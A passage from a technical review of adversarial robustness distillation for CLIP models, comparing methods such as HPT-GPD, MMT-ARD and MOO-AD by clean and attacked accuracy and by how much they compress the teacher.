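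The reason attacks transfer so poorly between CLIPs is unknown. Attacks do transfer between ordinary classifiers; those made on a ResNet-20 reduced a VGG-16's accuracy from 92.97% to 14.57%. Fu and colleagues suggest that training image and text encoders together allows the models to differ more, but they did not test this. PGD isn't designed to produce transferable attacks, so an attacker who aimed for transfer might do better.

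#### Training the student

The method, HPT-GPD, uses ViT-B/16 as the teacher and ViT-B/32 as the student. It trains on Tiny-ImageNet in two stages:

1. **Warm-up.** Minimise KL(T(x) || S(x')), which is ARD's distillation loss, at a low learning rate of 0.00005. Keep a moving average of the student's weights.
2. **Transfer.** Minimise KL(T(x') || S(x')) at a learning rate a thousand times higher. At the start of each epoch, move the weights halfway back to the average from the warm-up.

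The paper again writes the student's output first. The warm-up preserves zero-shot accuracy, and the second stage adds robustness. Without the warm-up loss, the student's accuracy was 52.31% on clean images and 38.06% under PGD-10, compared with 57.75% and 35.16% for the full method.

A theorem in the paper bounds the student's total error by its disagreement with the teacher plus the teacher's own error. The proof assumes that the loss satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The KL divergence does not satisfy this. The divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9) is 0.51, but going through (0.25, 0.75) gives 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.23. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

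#### Which attacks did the student face?

The student faced white-box attacks on its own weights as well as transferred attacks. The table combines results from Fu and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues, all averaged over the same 16 datasets for ViT-B/32 at 1/255.

| Method | Source | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Fu and colleagues | 59.88% | 17.38% | 1.74% |
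| TeCoA | Wang and colleagues | 46.99% | 26.96% | 10.33% |
| PMG-AFT | Wang and colleagues | 55.71% | 31.95% | 17.91% |
| PMG-AFT | Fu and colleagues | 55.18% | 29.95% | 5.58% |
| HPT-GPD | Fu and colleagues | 57.75% | 35.16% | 11.43% |

HPT-GPD is the most robust under PGD-10, but its accuracy falls by two thirds under AutoAttack. It still beats PMG-AFT in Fu and colleagues' measurements, but the PMG-AFT paper reports an accuracy for PMG-AFT three times as high as theirs. The paper's figures would put HPT-GPD 6.5 points behind PMG-AFT and only about one point ahead of TeCoA. Fu and colleagues used just two of AutoAttack's four attacks, which should make their figures higher, not lower. The claim that HPT-GPD is more robust than PMG-AFT remains doubtful until someone tests both under the same full attack.

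Fu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that used gradients from both the student and the teacher. The student scored 42.48%, seven points higher than under PGD against the student alone, so the combined attack was weaker. An attacker has no reason to fool the teacher, because the teacher isn't used after training.

Most of the robustness again seems to come from training on attacked images. When the student imitated the same teacher on clean images only, it scored 11.72% under attack, less than the original CLIP scored under PGD-10. An ensemble of the two ordinary CLIPs scored 18.07%.

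When Fu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 teacher on Tiny-ImageNet before distillation, the student's robust accuracy rose from 31.30% to 51.88% on that dataset but fell on all nine others in the comparison. The teacher had probably lost much of its zero-shot ability during fine-tuning and passed this loss on to the student.

### Students smaller than the teacher

In their main experiments, these methods reduce the number of parameters little or not at all. In FARE and PMG-AFT, student and teacher have the same architecture. In HPT-GPD, both image encoders have almost 90 million parameters, although the student does much less computation because it divides an image into 49 patches instead of 196. Fu and colleagues also distilled ViT-B/32 into a ResNet-50 with less than half as many parameters, and the ResNet-50 beat TeCoA on most datasets.

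#### MMT-ARD: two large CLIPs as teachers

*MMT-ARD* distils two ViT-L/14 encoders, one original and one adversarially fine-tuned, into smaller CLIPs on ImageNet. The clean teacher labels clean images and the robust teacher labels attacked ones, as in MTARD. For each image, the robust teacher gets more weight the more confident it is relative to the clean teacher. The table compares this method with distilling from the robust teacher alone. Each cell lists clean accuracy on ImageNet, then accuracy under PGD at 1/255 and at 4/255.

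| Student | Robust teacher only | Both teachers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 61.84% / 49.00% / 13.76% | 63.48% / 49.34% / 12.92% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.92% / 23.92% / 1.28% | 46.56% / 25.36% / 1.46% |
| ResNet-101 | 45.84% / 20.44% / 0.62% | 49.48% / 27.30% / 1.62% |

The abstract reports that ViT-B/32 gains 4.32 points of robust accuracy over a baseline of 45.02%. The baseline in the results table is 49.00%, so the gain there is only 0.34 points. The second teacher mainly raises clean accuracy, as it did on CIFAR. ResNet-101 gains almost seven points of robust accuracy at 1/255, but none of the students keeps much robust accuracy at 4/255.

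The confidence weighting also improves little on a well-chosen fixed weight. With equal weights on the two teachers' losses, ViT-B/32 scored 72.14% on clean images and 11.54% under attack at 2/255. With six times as much weight on the robust teacher as on the clean one, it scored 63.88% and 34.42%. The confidence weighting gave 63.48% and 34.78%. *MMT-ARD* does not report the robust teacher's accuracy under attack, so it is unknown how much of the teacher's robustness the students retain.

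#### MOO-AD: several attacks on each image

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience*, also start from a large, adversarially fine-tuned CLIP. They argue that the usual untargeted attack, which pushes an image towards any wrong class, covers too little of the teacher's behaviour. A targeted attack pushes the image towards a particular wrong class. In their tests at radii from 1/255 to 4/255, students trained with targeted attacks were less robust than those trained with untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the training dataset, but more robust on average on three other datasets.

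Their method, MOO-AD, therefore makes several different adversarial examples x'_i from each image and trains the student with

KL(T(x) || S(x)) + β · average over i of KL(T(x'_i) || S(x'_i))

plus a term that matches how the two networks' outputs are spread over the set. To keep the examples different, the attack numbers the classes and calculates the average class number under the student's probabilities. For an output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), that is 0.7 · 1 + 0.2 · 2 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.4. Some of the attacks push this average up and others push it down.

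The order of the classes is arbitrary, so outputs with similar averages can represent different mistakes. For example, an output split evenly between classes 1 and 3 has the same average as one that is certain of class 2. The measure can still produce variety, but it may not cover the possible mistakes evenly.

MOO-AD also favours examples that fool the teacher as well as the student, the opposite of CGARD's constraint. The student is then trained to match some of the teacher's mistakes so that it learns where the teacher's decision boundaries lie. In the same tests, this mixture of attacks improved robustness on ImageNet and the other datasets.

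#### Medical images and natural changes

*DGHFA* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues) distills two medical vision-language models, neither adversarially trained, into ResNet-18. The student learns from hard labels on clean and attacked images and from the teacher's soft labels on clean ones. Additional loss terms match the student's gradients to the teacher's and keep the student's features stable as attacks grow stronger. The printed gradient term subtracts gradients with respect to the weights, which is impossible because the two encoders have different numbers of weights. The intended gradients are probably with respect to the input pixels, as in KDIGA.

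On images of tissue samples in nine classes, the student distilled from a ViT-B/16 reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 86.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255. AdaAD scored 93.2% and 84.5%, and RSLAD 90.5% and 83.7%. The absolute robustness figures need caution, because a ResNet-18 with no defence scored 44.5% under the same attack, while undefended networks score about 0% on CIFAR-10 at this radius. Either these images are unusually hard to attack or the attack did not work properly.

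CLIP can also help small students handle non-adversarial changes, such as sketches and unusual renderings of familiar objects. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023) distilled CLIP into ViT-S, which has about 22 million parameters. The student averaged 42.7% across ImageNet and six altered versions with a ViT-L teacher, and 36.3% with a ResNet-101 teacher. The stronger CLIP model was the better teacher here, but this kind of robustness does not imply resistance to worst-case attacks.

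#### How much compression is there?

The table gives the approximate number of parameters in each student's image encoder as a share of its teacher's.

| Method | Teacher | Student | Relative size | Is the teacher robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14 | 100% | no |
| PMG-AFT | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 | 100% | no |
| HPT-GPD | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | 100% | no |
| MOO-AD | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | 29% | yes |
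| *MMT-ARD* | two ViT-L/14s | ViT-B/32 | 29% | one of the two |
| *MMT-ARD* | two ViT-L/14s | ResNet-50 | 13% | one of the two |
| DGHFA | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-18 | 13% | no |

Most of the evidence on CLIP therefore comes from students about as large as their teachers. *Robust SuperAlignment* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual direction, using a weaker vision-language model to supervise a stronger one.

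Only MOO-AD and *MMT-ARD* distil a robust CLIP into a smaller one, and their students are still large by CIFAR standards. ViT-B/32's image encoder has nearly twice as many parameters as WideResNet-34-10, the usual teacher on CIFAR. The smallest CLIP student in *MMT-ARD*, ResNet-50, has about 16 times as many parameters as MobileNetV2. It kept only 1.46% accuracy under attack at 4/255.
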